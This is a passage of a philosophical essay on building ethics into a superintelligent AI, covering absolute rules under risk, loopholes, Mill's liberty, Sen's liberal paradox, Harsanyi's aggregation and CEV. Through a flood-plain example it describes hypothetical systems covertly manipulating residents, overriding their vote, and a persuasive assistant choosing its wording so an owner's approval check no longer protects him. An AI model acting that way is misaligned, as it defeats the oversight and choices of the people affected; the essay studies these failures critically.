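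Designers can block this argument by forbidding the drastic step. Carlsmith's agent will not tell one lie now even to prevent five lies of its own later. Likewise, a system with an absolute rule against killing or disabling people now will not do so, however many future wrongs this would prevent. Some philosophers think that people should minimise their own violations over time, but designers don't have to build that view into a superintelligence.

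D'Alessandro also considers a system that tries to reduce its future wrongs without committing any now. He suggests that it might sterilise everyone by non-lethal means, if its rules allowed this. But most rule-based theories would forbid sterilising people without their consent, because it is seriously harmful and coercive, and designers could add an explicit rule against it.

More flexible theories are harder to make safe. In W. D. Ross's ethics, people must weigh several duties against one another. A duty not to create far more people who will suffer could outweigh even a strong duty not to harm living people. A threshold rule against killing would also permit killing if the system believed that 10²³ victims were at stake. The argument about future acts therefore succeeds against rules that a large enough number can override, though not against an absolute rule on what the system does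 now.

An absolute rule against killing would still let the system try to talk people out of having children. D'Alessandro notes that the system might need to convince only a few leaders who could persuade or compel everyone else. It might also buy up essential resources and charge so much for them that few people could afford a family. He thinks extinction would be a tragedy even if people agreed to it under this sort of influence, just as it is a tragedy when someone dies by suicide under social pressure.

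A rule against manipulation might not prevent this, because a superhuman persuader might never need to lie, and it is hard to say how much pressure is too much. This argument is stronger than the others, and it doesn't depend on the asymmetry, since any superintelligence with a strong opinion and permission to argue for it could have the same effect.

### Consent, and whether numbers count

Some rule-based theories forbid imposing serious harm on people without their consent. Everyone who is born will suffer some serious harm, and nobody can consent to it before birth, so several philosophers conclude that having children is wrong. Not having children violates nobody's rights, because the child never exists.

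T. M. Scanlon's theory appears safer because it allows only principles for living together that nobody could reasonably reject, and almost everyone would reject a principle that required extinction. But D'Alessandro worries about the word "reasonably", because a system certain of its own principles could dismiss every objection to them as irrational.

But requiring consent protects living people at least as clearly as it protects possible people. Living people can refuse to be killed or sterilised, and nearly all of them would. The system could overcome their refusals only by persuading them or by deciding for itself whose refusals counted. Designers can prevent the latter by making the system respect actual refusals, whether or not it finds them reasonable.

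D'Alessandro thinks that libertarian theories, which give people strong rights over their own bodies and property, may avoid some of these problems. Having a child doesn't obviously violate anyone's ownership of themselves. But a system that strictly respected these rights might be unable to stop a hobbyist from engineering a deadly virus in a garage.

He also examines the philosopher John Taurek's refusal to add up harms across people. Taurek argued that each person suffers only their own death, so a million deaths are no worse than one. Philosophers who accept this disagree about what to do when they can save either a few people or many. Some would still save the many, while others would toss a fair coin or one weighted by the numbers on each side.

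D'Alessandro calculates that tossing a weighted coin to choose between extinction and losing half the population would leave a one-in-three chance of extinction. This example doesn't work well, because the half who would die in the second case would also die in the first. Preventing extinction would save the other half without making anyone worse off, so even Taurek would have no reason to toss a coin.

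The danger is real when the choice is between saving different people. If a system could save either one person or everyone else on Earth, a rule of flipping a fair coin would create a 50% chance of losing everyone else. Designers should clearly avoid that rule. They could instead choose a more moderate view, on which deaths add up but no number of headaches can outweigh a death.

### Absolute prohibitions under risk

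If absolute rules are the best defence against these arguments, designers could add a few to whatever moral theory they prefer. The system would follow the theory except where it recommended a forbidden act, such as killing people. But it is rarely certain whether an act will kill someone. Sending out a delivery van, for example, could lead to a fatal crash. If the rule forbids any act with even a tiny chance of causing a death, the system can do almost nothing.

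Suppose, then, that the rule forbids only acts with a 1% or greater chance of killing someone. The system carries out 1,000 acts, each with an independent 0.5% chance of killing one person. Every act passes, but the chance of at least one death is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

or about 99.3%. The expected number of deaths is five.

The designers could apply the 1% limit to the whole series. Each of the 1,000 acts could then have a risk of at most about 0.001%, and a system that acted millions of times a day would soon have to stop. They would also have to say which acts belong to the same series. Otherwise, the system could divide a plan with a risk of nearly 5% into ten steps of 0.5% each.

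A rule with a single limit on the probability of harm also ignores the size of the harm. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine pressing a button that brings a modest benefit but has a chance, just below the limit, of killing one person. You then learn that it might kill a million people instead, with the same probability. If that probability is 0.9%, the expected number of deaths is 9,000. Surely you should reconsider, but the rule still allows you to press the button.

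Designers could deal with this by limiting expected deaths to 0.01 per act. That would permit up to a 1% risk of killing one person, but only a one in 100 million risk of killing a million people. The rule would still ignore any lives the act might save. Suppose half the residents of the flood plain ask for help to leave, and there is a 2% chance that a bus crash kills one of them. Arranging the buses would cause 0.02 expected deaths and prevent about 50, but the rule would forbid it. If the designers let the 50 lives count in favour of the buses, they are weighing outcomes again, and they have to decide how many lives would justify how much risk.

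D’Alessandro raises another problem. If every option breaks the rule, the system still needs to choose the least bad one. A list that says only "forbidden" doesn't distinguish an act that kills 1,000 people from one that kills everybody. He cites the philosopher Mitchell Barrington, who thinks an adequate theory should do all of the following:

- forbid acts that are very likely to violate a duty, whatever their consequences
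- allow sufficiently small risks when the consequences justify them
- make any violations as mild as possible
- stay sensitive to small probabilities
- put higher duties before less important considerations.

According to D'Alessandro, no theory that tries to do this has won wide acceptance. Prohibitions can still be useful despite being arbitrary, just as speed limits are arbitrary but save lives. But most drivers don't look for the most dangerous thing the law allows, whereas a system with strong goals might search for whatever its rules don't forbid.

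### Acts that the rules do not mention

Forbidding a system's preferred act may achieve little, because whatever made that act effective probably makes similar acts effective too. This "nearest unblocked neighbour" problem can arise even when the system obeys a sensible rule to the letter. Suppose an AI assistant must ask its owner before making any large purchase. If it is extremely persuasive, it can consider a thousand ways of asking and choose one that will get the answer it wants. The owner then loses the protection that the rule was supposed to give, even though the assistant always asks. The flood-plain system could likewise pick, from thousands of true warnings, one that would make the residents leave.

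A superintelligence is also likely to face situations that the people who wrote its rules never imagined, partly because it will create some of those situations itself. For instance, a rule about misleading news reports may not cover a new technology that influences people in their sleep.

One reply is that a system doesn't have to apply its rules mechanically. An honest person selling a car with faulty brakes won't use a literally true sentence to hide the fault, because they realise it would mislead the buyer. They can do this without trying to make the whole world as honest as possible. A superintelligence could likewise ask whether each new plan defeats the purpose of its rules. Getting better at finding loopholes would also make it better at recognising when a plan relies on one.

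This is a good reply to the claim that rules must be either rigid or useless, but it assumes that the system cares about the purpose and understands it correctly. If developers trained a system for years to increase sales, it might learn to interpret honesty narrowly. Its idea of honesty might also have odd gaps, so that it would sincerely approve an advertisement that any neutral observer would call fraudulent.

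The designers also have to decide what a rule is for. A rule against manipulation will be harder to override if its purpose is to let people make their own decisions than if it is only to produce good outcomes. Even then, it isn't obvious how the system would leave a decision to the residents. If it can predict how they will vote after each possible warning, it can't avoid influencing the result, because saying nothing would influence it too. But it can choose the warning that best helps them understand the flood risk, without considering how each warning would change the vote.

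## Whether liberty can be one of the outcomes a system promotes

Designers who find good rules too hard to write could try to make the system value liberty instead. A consequentialist can value liberty as a means to other goods, because people who run their own lives tend to end up better off, or for its own sake, in which case U must include it separately.

### Liberty as a means

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may interfere with an adult's conduct only to prevent harm to others. He was a utilitarian, and he defended this principle because he thought people would be better off in the long run if society followed it. He declined to base his case on any abstract right to be left alone.

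Mill argues in part that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else does, so when the public interferes in someone's private life, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place. He adds that a coat won't fit unless it is made to your measure or you have a whole warehouse to choose from, and that a life is harder to fit than a coat.

A superintelligence could learn what suits each person. Suppose that residents pick the option that turns out best for them 70% of the time, a government official would pick it 50% of the time, and the system would pick it 95% of the time. The argument from knowledge is then a reason against letting the official decide, but a reason for letting the system decide. The system would still need evidence of what people want, and much of that evidence comes from watching them choose, so it would lose information if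 it took over every decision. It therefore has a reason to leave people some choices, though not necessarily the dangerous ones.

Mill also discusses a case much like the flood plain. If someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them, you may pull them back, because they don't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thinks you should warn them and let them cross, since nobody else can judge whether their reason for crossing is worth the risk. The flood has a 10% chance of happening and the residents have heard the warning, so Mill's view supports option A (warn them and accept their vote) for adults risking their own lives.

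This argument may hold even if a superintelligence can judge how much a resident's home means to them. If the resident has never considered whether the house is worth a 2% chance of death, there may be no answer for the system to discover, because the answer may depend on what the resident decides when they do consider it. Deciding for them would not reveal what that answer would have been.

Mill exempted children from his principle, along with societies he called barbarous, for which he was willing to accept a despot who aimed at their improvement. His test was whether people can improve through free and equal discussion. Adults don't lose that ability when somebody cleverer arrives, so the exemption wouldn't apply to us just because we were like children next to a superintelligence. The requirement that discussion be equal is more of a problem, because discussion with a superhuman persuader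 may be unequal even if it is free.

The rest of Mill's case depends much less on who judges best. He thinks people develop perception, judgment and self-control by making choices, much as they develop muscles by using them. He concedes that a person could be steered along a good path without any of this, but asks what "his comparative worth as a human being" would be. He imagines machines in human form that build houses, fight battles, try court cases and even say prayers, and thinks it would be a considerable loss to exchange people for them. A system that always chose well for us would cause this loss more surely than a clumsy government, because we would have fewer reasons to insist on choosing for ourselves.

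But if choosing matters only as practice, the system could let people practise on safe choices. Parents let a small child choose between two jumpers, but not whether to play on a motorway. The residents could vote on the new town's parks while the system decided whether they moved there. To defend the vote on the flood, Mill needs his stronger claim that a person's own way of living is best for them because it is their own, even if another way would be better in itself.

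A consequentialist who accepts even the stronger claim may still have reason to override the vote, because people who drown can no longer make choices. If each of the 100 people expected to die would otherwise have run their own life for another 40 years, accepting the vote means losing 4,000 years of self-directed living. A system that aimed to maximize such years might well override the vote.

### Liberty in the measure of outcomes

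Instead of counting years of self-directed life, designers could count breaches of liberty, meaning acts of coercion or manipulation, and subtract an amount V for each:

U = −(deaths) − V × (breaches)

If we left out the deaths, this would be the "utilitarianism of rights" that Nozick rejected. In 1982 the economist Amartya Sen defended a related but broader view, which he called a goal rights system. Respect for rights is one of its goals, alongside others such as people's welfare. We judge outcomes by these goals and choose acts partly by how they affect respect for rights.

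In one of Sen's examples, Donna learns that a gang is planning to beat up her friend Ali. The only way she can find out where to warn him is to break into Charles's room and look through his papers. A strict constraint against break-ins forbids this. A utilitarian who counts only pleasure might forbid it too, if the gang is large and would enjoy the beating enough. In a goal rights system, Ali's right not to be beaten counts for more than Charles's privacy, so Donna should break in. This seems right, and it is a good reason to want a superintelligence to protect people's rights as well as avoid violating them itself.

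The difficulty is how far such a system would go. Suppose that five people are each about to coerce somebody, and the system can stop them only by coercing one innocent person. The result depends on how its ranking treats its own breaches:

| How the system counts breaches | It stays out | It coerces one person | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every breach costs V, whoever commits it | −5V | −V | Coerces one person |
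| Only its own breaches count | 0 | −V | Stays out |
| Its own breaches cost 10V, other people's cost V | −5V | −10V | Stays out |

The first ranking is neutral, because the total is the same whoever commits the breach. The other two are agent-relative. Under the neutral ranking, the system coerces the innocent person however large V is. Designers who care passionately about liberty might raise V from 100 to a million, but this would only strengthen the system's reason to commit breaches itself to prevent other people's.

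A neutral system would lock people up on the basis of forecasts. Suppose it identifies residents who each have a 30% chance of coercing five others this year. Leaving one of them free means 1.5 expected breaches (0.30 × 5), while locking that person up is only one. The system would therefore lock up the whole group, although 70% of them would have coerced nobody. Human police forces rarely have forecasts good enough to try this, but a superintelligence would, so it would have more occasions to interfere.

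An agent-relative system would not use coercion itself to prevent the five breaches. It could still warn the likely victims or help the police with lawful investigations, but if these measures failed, it would let the breaches happen. The third ranking in the table partly addresses the victims' obvious complaint. Its multiplier of ten stops the system from coercing one person to prevent five breaches, but allows it to do so to prevent eleven. This makes the ranking a threshold rule, and as with other threshold rules, the choice of limit needs a justification.

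Designers also have to define what counts as the system's own breach. If the system persuades the mayor to lock up the 30% group, the arrests are the mayor's acts, and an agent-relative ranking might leave them out. The ranking would have to include coercion that the system arranges as well as coercion that it carries out.

### Turning rules into rankings

These agent-relative rankings are examples of consequentialising. Portmore's method, in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007), is to rank outcomes by whatever a rule-based theory treats as relevant to right and wrong. In James Dreier's example, a theory that forbids breaking promises becomes one that counts a broken promise as a bad consequence. "Consequence" here has to include the act itself as well as what happens afterwards.

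That change isn't enough by itself. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Two broken promises are presumably worse than one, but most people think Abe should keep his. Sen and others therefore let the ranking of outcomes depend on who is ranking them. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should prefer the outcome in which he keeps his and the other two break theirs, while a bystander may prefer the reverse. Similarly, as Dreier observes, it is reasonable for me to care more about my children's safety than yours, and for you to do the opposite.

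Some philosophers consequentialise because they find it hard to believe that we should ever prefer a worse outcome to a better one, but don't want to give up common moral judgments. Others hope to show that the two kinds of theory differ only in how they are stated, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Seth Lazar has a more practical aim. He wants to apply decision theory to rule-based ethics so that it can guide people who don't know exactly what their acts will do.

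Suppose the system is about to send every resident a leaflet about the flood, and there is a 2% chance that the wording will amount to manipulation. A bare rule against manipulation doesn't settle whether to send it. If manipulation is as bad as losing 100 lives, a 2% risk of it is as bad as losing two, and the system should send the leaflet if it expects to save more than two lives. This is convenient, but the figure of 100 did not come from the rule, which forbids manipulation without specifying how many lives avoiding it is worth.

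One old objection is that consequentialising gets the explanation backwards. E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross thought that if broken promises are bad, they are bad because it is wrong to break them. Christopher Howard raises a related objection using a case in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. He argues that your reason to refuse should be the value of the person you would kill, but that the consequentialist account makes it your own preference not to be a killer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reply on behalf of consequentialisers, which is that you may owe the sixth person respect, and this may be why you should prefer an outcome in which you don't kill them.

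Two systems with the same complete ranking will act the same way, whichever of these explanations their makers believe. But no designer can write out a complete ranking, so the explanation affects how people fill in the gaps. A designer who thinks the point is to keep the system from manipulating anyone itself may accept it getting a contractor to manipulate the town, while a designer who thinks the point is respect for the residents will not. Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017) similarly treats whether we should consequentialise a theory as a more important question than whether we can.

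Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that we can't always do it. Brown takes consequentialism to be the view that an act is right if and only if it brings about the best available outcome according to one complete ranking of possible worlds. Brown then proves that this is equivalent to three conditions, and finds familiar moral theories that break each of them:

- **The same options are right for everyone.** Compare a world in which I violate a right and you violate none with a world in which you violate one and I violate none. A theory of side constraints tells me to choose the second and you to choose the first, so no single ranking fits us both.
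- **There is always a right option.** If you have promised the last seat on a bus to two people, and breaking a promise is always wrong, then whatever you do is wrong. But in any finite list of options, a complete ranking puts at least one at the top.
- **A right option always beats a wrong one.** If one option is right and another wrong when both are available, the second can't become right in a different situation where the first is still available.

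The last condition rules out some theories on which an act only has to be good enough. Brown's example permits any outcome with at least 80% of the well-being of the best one. If the available totals are 80, 100 and 120, the cut-off is 96, so 100 is permitted and 80 is not. If 120 is replaced by 60, the cut-off falls to 80, and 80 is permitted even though 100 is still available. So a superintelligence that aimed only for a good enough future, as Yudkowsky guesses people would want, might not be maximising any single ranking.

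For designers, it is probably an advantage that a ranking always has a top option, since a system that finds every option forbidden still has to do something. The limit on agent-relative theories matters more. One might reply that everyone can share the goal of respecting rights themselves, just as every runner in a race has the goal of winning. Brown answers that this is a different goal for each person. In *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, Nathan Robert Howard disagrees and defends a form of consequentialism that combines neutral value with agent-centred constraints.

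Much of this dispute is over what to call consequentialism, but the example of the runners has a practical implication. Suppose two AI systems each rank their own breaches as especially bad, and a single breach by either would prevent five. Each would then rank it as better for the other to commit that breach. Neither may manipulate or force the other into it if AI systems count as possible victims of a breach. If they don't, designers would need another rule to stop one system from tricking the other.

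### Sen's liberal paradox

Liberty can conflict with giving people what they want, even when they all agree. Sen (1970) proved this from very weak assumptions in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*.

One of Sen's assumptions is that everyone should have the final say over at least some private matters. His example is whether you sleep on your back or your belly, which should be up to you even if most of your neighbours want you to sleep on your back. The proof needs only two people who each have the final say over one such matter. Another assumption is the weak Pareto principle, under which society should rank one outcome above another if everyone prefers it. Sen also assumes that people may have any preferences.

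In one example, a prude and a lewd person have a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. The prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it than let the lewd person enjoy it. The lewd person would enjoy reading it, but would be even more pleased if the prude had to read it.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
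| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

Now rank the three outcomes for the two of them together:

1. Whether the prude reads the book or leaves it unread is the prude's own business. The prude prefers not to, so "nobody reads" ranks above "prude reads".
2. Whether the lewd person reads it or leaves it unread is the lewd person's own business. The lewd person prefers to, so "lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads".
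3. Both prefer "prude reads" to "lewd reads", so "prude reads" ranks above "lewd reads".

Together these put "prude reads" above "lewd reads", "lewd reads" above "nobody reads", and "nobody reads" above "prude reads". Each outcome is worse than another, so none is best. A system that uses the expected-utility formula gives every outcome a number, and a ranking by number can't contain a cycle like this. So no U can rank the outcomes in a way that respects both people's say over their own reading and also follows their unanimous preference.

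A system that added up how strongly people felt would avoid the cycle but would give up individual say. Suppose the prude scores "nobody reads" 10, "prude reads" 5 and "lewd reads" 0, while the lewd person scores "prude reads" 10, "lewd reads" 8 and "nobody reads" 0. "Prude reads" has the highest total, 15, against 10 for "nobody reads" and 8 for "lewd reads", so the system makes the prude read the book. If the lewd person cares less and lowers those scores to 4, 3 and 0, "nobody reads" wins with 10, and the system has to keep the book from the lewd person, who wants to read it. If each of them decided only about their own reading, the result would be "lewd reads", but that can never have the highest total because both of them prefer "prude reads".

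Sen's paradox concerns liberty as he defines it, but List argues in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* (2004) that a version of it also affects non-domination, the idea that nobody should have uncontrolled power over another's choices.

### Ways out of the paradox

The prude and the lewd person could agree that the prude will read the book and the lewd person won't. Both prefer this to the outcome they would reach separately, and neither loses any liberty, since both agreed. A system could help them find such deals and then let them decide. But if its U depends only on who reads the book, it has no reason to wait for an agreement. It could make the prude read and point out that both of them prefer this. Enforcing the deal would also be awkward, because someone would have to check that the prude was reading the book and the lewd person wasn't, and what they read was supposed to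 be private.

Allan Gibbard proposed instead that people sometimes give up a right when using it would backfire. If the prude insists on leaving the book unread, the lewd person's right to read it leads to "lewd reads", which the prude likes least of all. A sensible prude would therefore waive the right not to read it, which removes the cycle and leaves "prude reads" ranked highest. This is reasonable enough when people waive their own rights, but a superintelligence that could infer a waiver from a person's preferences could take away almost any liberty without asking. On the flood plain, it might conclude that the residents had waived their right to vote because they would rather be alive. To prevent this, the system would have to ask people whether they waive a right, and accept a refusal.

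The third way out is to ignore meddlesome preferences. Julian Blau showed that the paradox, at least for two people, requires people who care more about others' private choices than about their own. Suppose we count each person's wishes only about their own reading. The unanimous preference in step 3 then no longer counts, and "lewd reads" comes first, followed by "nobody reads" and "prude reads". The system then has to accept an outcome that both people like less than one it could easily provide.

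The system also has to decide which preferences are meddlesome. A wish that your neighbour would sleep on their back is an easy case. Harder cases are a parent who wants a teenage son to stop reading violent novels, and a resident who wants the neighbours to stay on the flood plain because the school will close if they leave. These people are affected by what others do, so their wishes are not mere nosiness. A system that only satisfies preferences has no way to tell which ones are meddlesome. It also needs a theory of rights, which is a view about which matters belong to whom.

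Sen suggested that liberty may depend in the end on people developing values that respect one another's personal choices. If the prude and the lewd person cared less about each other's reading, there would be no conflict to resolve. A superintelligence would need to be careful with this advice, since the quickest way to follow it might be to change what people want, as the system does to the residents in option B.

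Some economists and philosophers think it is a mistake to define rights in terms of how people rank outcomes. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura argue in *Individual Rights Revisited* that Sen's definition often conflicts with our ordinary idea of a right. Suppose you are free to wear a blue or a white shirt to a party, and you want to match your friend. You wear blue because you guess your friend will, but your friend wears white. You would rather have worn white, so you didn't get the outcome you preferred in a matter that was yours to decide. But nobody interfered with you, and it would be odd to say that anyone had violated your rights.

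On their alternative, a right is part of the rules of the game, which specify what each person may do. The prude may leave the book alone, and the lewd person may read it. They have freely produced whatever outcome follows, even if both would have preferred a different one. Society doesn't need to rank "lewd reads" above any other outcome. Many people will find this closer to what they mean by liberty. A right of this kind is also closer to a constraint than to a goal, because the system respects it by letting people act as the rules allow, however it ranks the result.

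In *Rights*, Sugden (1993) describes Sen as objecting that this approach is too inflexible to trade one violation of rights against another. For example, if Donna must respect the rules of the game, she may not break into Charles's room to save Ali. This is the same disagreement as the one between Nozick and the defenders of goal rights.

A compromise in the spirit of Mill is to apply unanimity to the rules rather than to each result. Perhaps everybody would prefer a society where people choose their own books, even though this sometimes leads to a result that nobody likes best. A rule utilitarian could then have the system look for the code of rights that works best overall and let people choose freely within it, even when the system could see that an exception would please everyone affected.

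### How much the vote has to weigh

In the flood plain case, option A scores −100 for its expected deaths. If overriding the town's vote counts as a single breach, options B (covert manipulation) and C (force) each score −V. Option A therefore scores highest only if V is greater than 100, meaning that respecting the vote is worth more than 100 lives.

With 5,000 residents, that means each of them would accept a 2% risk of death to keep the decision in the town's hands. Designers could ask residents what risk they would accept instead of choosing V themselves. If the average answer were 3%, V would be 150 and the system should accept the vote. The answers would be less useful for the children, who face the same risk but can't sensibly be asked.

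The system could also count breaches person by person, but the total then depends on which people it counts. Suppose that of 4,000 adult residents, 2,400 would vote to stay and 1,600 to leave. The system could reverse the vote by changing only 401 minds.

| What counts as a breach | Breaches in B | Breaches in C | A wins if each breach costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding the town's vote | 1 | 1 | 100 lives |
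| Overriding a person who voted, or would have voted, to stay | 2,400 | 2,400 | about 0.04 lives |
| Manipulating or forcibly moving a person against their will | 401 | 2,400 | about 0.25 lives |

In the last row, where each breach counts as 0.1 lives lost, A scores −100, C scores −240, and B scores only −40.1. A system that counted liberty this way would protect it by secretly manipulating the 401 residents who were easiest to persuade. It would prefer manipulation to force because manipulation affects fewer people. The residents might think manipulation was worse, since they could at least see and resist a forced move. Designers could give manipulation more weight than force, but they would have to notice the problem first.

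An agent-relative ranking doesn't change any of this. It gives more weight to the system's own breaches than to other people's, but a flood isn't a breach by anyone, so the only comparison is between V and the deaths. The ranking would matter if the council were about to move everyone by force and the system could stop it only by tricking the councillors.

However large the weight, a bad enough forecast can outweigh it. With V at 150, the system accepts the vote while the chance of the flood is below 15% and overrides it above that. If the forecast rises from 14% to 16%, the residents lose the right to decide, and they may never learn that they have lost it. A threshold rule also lets a bad enough forecast override the right, and many people will think this correct when the numbers are extreme.

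Someone who wants the vote to stand whatever the forecast could follow Dreier's suggestion for absolute constraints and rank any breach as worse than any number of deaths. But this ranking has the same problem with small risks as absolute rules. If the system first compares options by their chance of a breach, it might not warn the residents at all, because a leaflet might mislead someone.

A consequentialist can therefore build a system that accepts this vote, values the residents' freedom for its own sake, and treats manipulating people itself as worse than manipulation by others. But the system can't always give people both what they unanimously want and control over their own affairs. And if it gives these values finite weight, the residents keep the decision only while the system's estimate of the danger stays below a threshold that someone else may have chosen.

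## Whether such a system can be fair

A system can value freedom highly and still treat some people unfairly, for instance by protecting most of a town in a way that leaves one street worse off. Its fairness depends partly on how it distributes gains and losses, and partly on whose values its makers consulted.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

Utilitarians judge an outcome by the total well-being in it. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Mill and Sidgwick argued for utilitarianism but took the adding up for granted. The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave an argument for it. Applied to an AI system, as in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), the argument has three conditions:

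1. Each person's preferences obey the axioms of expected-utility theory, so that a number uᵢ can represent how much person *i* wants each outcome.
2. The system's own preferences obey the same axioms.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the system. The options may be gambles.

Harsanyi proved that the system must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

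The weights stay the same whatever the outcome. To see why other rules fail, suppose the system judges each outcome only by how well the worst-off person does. It can give Ann and Bob 4 each, or toss a coin and give one of them 10 and the other 0. The toss is worth 5 on average to each of them, so both prefer it. But one of them will end up with 0 however the coin lands, so the system scores the toss at 0 and gives them 4 each instead.

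The theorem doesn't show that everyone should have equal weight. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) explains that equal weights mean nothing until someone fixes the scale of each person's utilities. Multiplying all of Ann's utilities by 100 leaves her preferences unchanged but makes her count for 100 times as much in an unweighted sum. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights by imagining someone with an equal chance of turning out to be anyone.

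People also have to agree about probabilities, as *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out. Suppose Ann wants to stay on the flood plain because she is sure there will be no flood, while Bob wants to stay because he is sure there will be one and plans to sell boats. They agree on staying, but no single forecast supports both of their reasons. A superintelligence with better forecasts than either would have little reason to follow this kind of agreement.

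Some people have no complete set of preferences to add up. Someone may be unable to say whether a career abroad would be better than, worse than or exactly as good as a life near their family. Small departures from unanimity matter less than these gaps, because *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that the weighted sum still holds approximately when its conditions are nearly met.

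### Tossing a coin for the medicine

Suppose Ann and Bob are equally ill, and there is one dose of a medicine that is worth 1 to whoever gets it. Giving it to Ann produces a total of 1 + 0 = 1. Tossing a coin produces

0.5 × (1 + 0) + 0.5 × (0 + 1) = 1

The totals are equal, yet the coin seems fairer because it gives Bob a chance. The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection in 1967, and *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) lists his work among the debates about equity that followed Harsanyi's theorem.

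The objection is to condition 2. If it is equally good for Ann or Bob to have the medicine, a system that obeys the axioms must rate a coin toss between them as equally good. If Ann's benefit would be 1.1 and Bob's 1, the system will give Ann the medicine without a toss, since the expected benefit of a toss is only 1.05.

A system that simply preferred coin tosses would have a different problem. After the coin landed in Ann's favour, the system would again have to choose between giving her the medicine and tossing a coin. If it still preferred to toss, it would keep tossing and never give anyone the medicine.

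Harsanyi's defenders can answer that the fairness of the procedure is part of the outcome. "Ann gets the medicine after a fair toss" is then better than "Ann gets the medicine because the system picked her". If getting the medicine to someone is worth 1 and a fair procedure adds 0.1, tossing the coin scores 1.1 and picking Ann scores 1. After the toss, there is no reason to toss again, because Ann has already won fairly.

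One drawback of this answer is that designers must decide how much value to give a fair procedure. If they set it at 0.1, the system will still pick Ann outright if she would benefit by more than 1.2. If neither Ann nor Bob cares how the system decides, the extra 0.1 doesn't reflect either one's preferences, so the system is no longer just adding those up. The axioms also rule out much less, because almost any pattern of choices looks consistent if we can keep adding details to the outcomes.

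A superintelligence might be able to predict a coin toss. It could then choose the winner by choosing when to toss the coin, so it would need a lottery whose result it couldn't foresee.

### Who bears the losses

So far, all 5,000 residents of the flood plain have faced the same 2% risk of death. Suppose instead that 1,000 live on low ground and would all drown in a flood, while the other 4,000 would be safe. Each low-ground resident has a 10% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is still 100, so a system that only adds up lives would rate the two cases the same. But the 4,000 could now outvote the 1,000 without risking their own lives.

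In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls objected that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons, because it treats a whole society like one person who trades a loss today for a gain tomorrow. Nozick makes a similar point with his example of the dentist. Keeping the upper town's shops and views doesn't compensate anyone who drowns.

Rawls and Harsanyi both asked what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Harsanyi would multiply the one in five chance of living on the low ground by the 10% risk of dying there, which gives 2%, the same risk as in the town where everyone shares it. Rawls thought people would look at the worst position they might end up in, and a 10% risk is worse than 2%. Harsanyi replied in 1975 that someone who always planned for the worst case could never cross a street.

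Rawls's principles, as *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* sets them out, begin with equal basic liberties for everyone. They allow social and economic inequalities only if the better positions are open to all under fair equality of opportunity and the inequalities bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged.

A more moderate option is to give extra weight to gains for worse-off people without ignoring everyone else. One way to do this is to add up the square roots of people's well-being. Suppose the system can carry out one of three projects, which would leave an upper-town household and a low-ground household with these levels of well-being:

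| Project | Upper town | Low ground | Total | Total of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand the harbour | 100 | 4 | 104 | 12 |
| Raise the roads | 64 | 36 | 100 | 14 |
| Rebuild the low-ground houses | 40 | 40 | 80 | 12.6 |

The harbour ranks first by simple addition. The houses rank first if only the worse-off household counts, although choosing them over the roads leaves the upper town 24 worse off and the low ground 4 better off. The roads rank first using square roots.

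Giving priority to the worse off also conflicts with unanimity. Suppose both households prefer a gamble with a 50% chance of 100 and a 50% chance of 0, which averages 50, to a certain 36. The square-root rule scores the gamble at 0.5 × 10 = 5 per household and the certain 36 at 6, so the system would refuse a gamble that both households wanted. This is a mild form of paternalism, and designers who want to protect the worse off may have to accept some of it.

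### Why CEV includes everyone

Before a system can weigh people's interests, someone has to decide whose wishes it will consult. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the system works out what all living people would want if they knew more and thought better. Yudkowsky defends this choice by imagining a man called Dennis, who thinks it would be fair for him to own the world. You wouldn't want the programmers to listen to Dennis, but you can't ask them to give the world to you instead. Yudkowsky would delete your name from any advice before reading it, so you can only recommend a general rule.

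The al-Qaeda fundamentalists in his story about rival programmers would like him to consult only Muslims, but they know he would refuse. He thinks they would settle for asking him to consult the whole world, which is also what he would ask of them.

Including everyone should also give people less reason to fight over the starting point, because it would matter less who builds the first superintelligence. If it will serve only its makers, everyone else has a reason to race them or sabotage their work. But a government confident of winning the race might still prefer a system that served only its own citizens. Yudkowsky addresses his argument to developers who worry that their own values may be mistaken, and he admits that even they might find something to fight over.

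*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* is more pessimistic. It argues that no developer with a realistic chance of building an impartially benevolent system has an incentive to do so, because companies need investors and must obey national laws. Trying to build one could also give its creators enormous power.

### The extrapolated majority

Consulting everyone doesn't protect people whose values few others share. Yudkowsky considers a world in which only 20% of people would care about kindness and fairness, even after reflection. The other 80% might allow anyone with enough computing power to create conscious beings and torture them, since selfish people would lose nothing by it. They might also exclude the 20% from later decisions. Yudkowsky accepts that CEV, as he describes it, could lead to this.

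He still refuses to write a bill of rights into the starting procedure. He expects that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong, and he thinks that imposing them would amount to taking over the world. He guesses that people would add a bill of rights to whatever replaces CEV. Until then, the main protection is that the programmers, or a "Last Judge" they appoint, could switch the system off before it takes effect.

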